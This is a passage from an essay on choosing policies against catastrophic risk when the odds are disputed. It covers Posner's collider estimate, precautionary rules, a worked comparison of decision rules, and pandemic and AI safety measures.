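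Drastic measures also concentrate power, and that power could outlast the belief that justified it. Shulman and Thornley describe what a government might do if it thought the loss of future generations outweighed everything else. It could pay scientists to stop working on slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund these measures. They think voters would reject such policies, and that a government guided by ordinary cost-benefit analysis would reduce existential risk by almost as much. They would add refuges to help civilisation recover, if citizens were willing to pay for them.

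### Choosing without agreed odds

Economists speak of deep uncertainty when people can't agree on the probabilities, or even on which model to use. Maximising expected value is still possible, but the answer may depend on a number that is little more than a guess. In 2004 the American judge Richard Posner calculated that running the RHIC collider would do $100 million more harm than good. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article, explains how sensitive this result was to his assumptions. Posner valued each life at $50,000, so the deaths of 6 billion people came to $300 trillion, and he then doubled the total as a "crude adjustment" for future generations. At $7 million per life, the loss would have been 140 times larger. *Economic Analysis of Global Catastrophic Risks Under Uncertainty* (2025) reports a similar objection from climate researchers, who argue that expected values are an insufficient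 guide to climate catastrophes.

A strict precautionary rule doesn't require estimating the odds. *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014) argues that ruin lasts forever, so its harm is infinite, and any probability above zero multiplied by an infinite harm is infinite. No finite benefit can then justify the risk. But the rule gives no guidance when every option carries some chance of ruin. Building advanced AI might end humanity, and so might a pandemic that advanced AI would have stopped. The harm may also be finite, since humanity will presumably die out one day anyway. In Thorstad's model, with a risk of 20 percent per century, the expected value of the whole future is only four times the value of one century.

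A less extreme rule sets a fixed limit on the probability of catastrophe. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, Kent's paper on colliders, discusses requiring a yearly chance far below 1 in 10^15. Kent admits that this might be too strict given an experiment's benefits, and that avoiding risk also has drawbacks. He adds that a large benefit can justify a risk without making it negligible.

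The rules can lead to different choices, as this example shows. Suppose one group of experts puts the risk of extinction at 0.1 percent and another at 5 percent, and a life is worth $1 million. A research programme would cost $10 per person and remove a twentieth of the risk. Halting a technology would cost $15,000 per person and remove half of it. The table adds the cost of each option to the expected loss from the risk that remains.

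| Choice | Loss per person if the risk is 0.1% | Loss per person if the risk is 5% |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | $1,000 | $50,000 |
| Cheap research | $960 | $47,510 |
| Halt the technology | $15,500 | $40,000 |

A government that prepares for the worst case would halt the technology. One that gives both groups equal weight would choose the research, which has an average loss of about $24,000, compared with nearly $28,000 for the halt. A government that wants to limit its possible regret would also choose the research, because halting could be $14,540 worse than the best option and the research at most $7,510 worse. If the second group had said 10 percent instead of 5, all three governments would choose the halt. Doing nothing is worse than the research in both columns, so a government can reject it without settling the probability.

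A government could adopt measures against pandemics without believing that any pandemic could end humanity. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics as bad have struck about once a century. Shulman and Thornley calculate that cutting the yearly chance of another from 1 percent to 0.8 percent is worth $32 billion a year, more than their proposed measures would cost.

Measures like this are harder to find for AI. Research into how models work, independent testing and secure laboratories would help against fraud and cyberattacks as well as against a takeover, though Nielsen's worry that safety work speeds up dangerous capabilities applies to some of them. If the higher estimates are right, cheap measures also leave most of the danger in place. Stronger action is then easier to justify when people can reverse it. A government can lift a temporary limit on the largest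 training runs if the danger turns out to be small, though the limit will have caused some delay, but it may never be able to dismantle a worldwide surveillance system.
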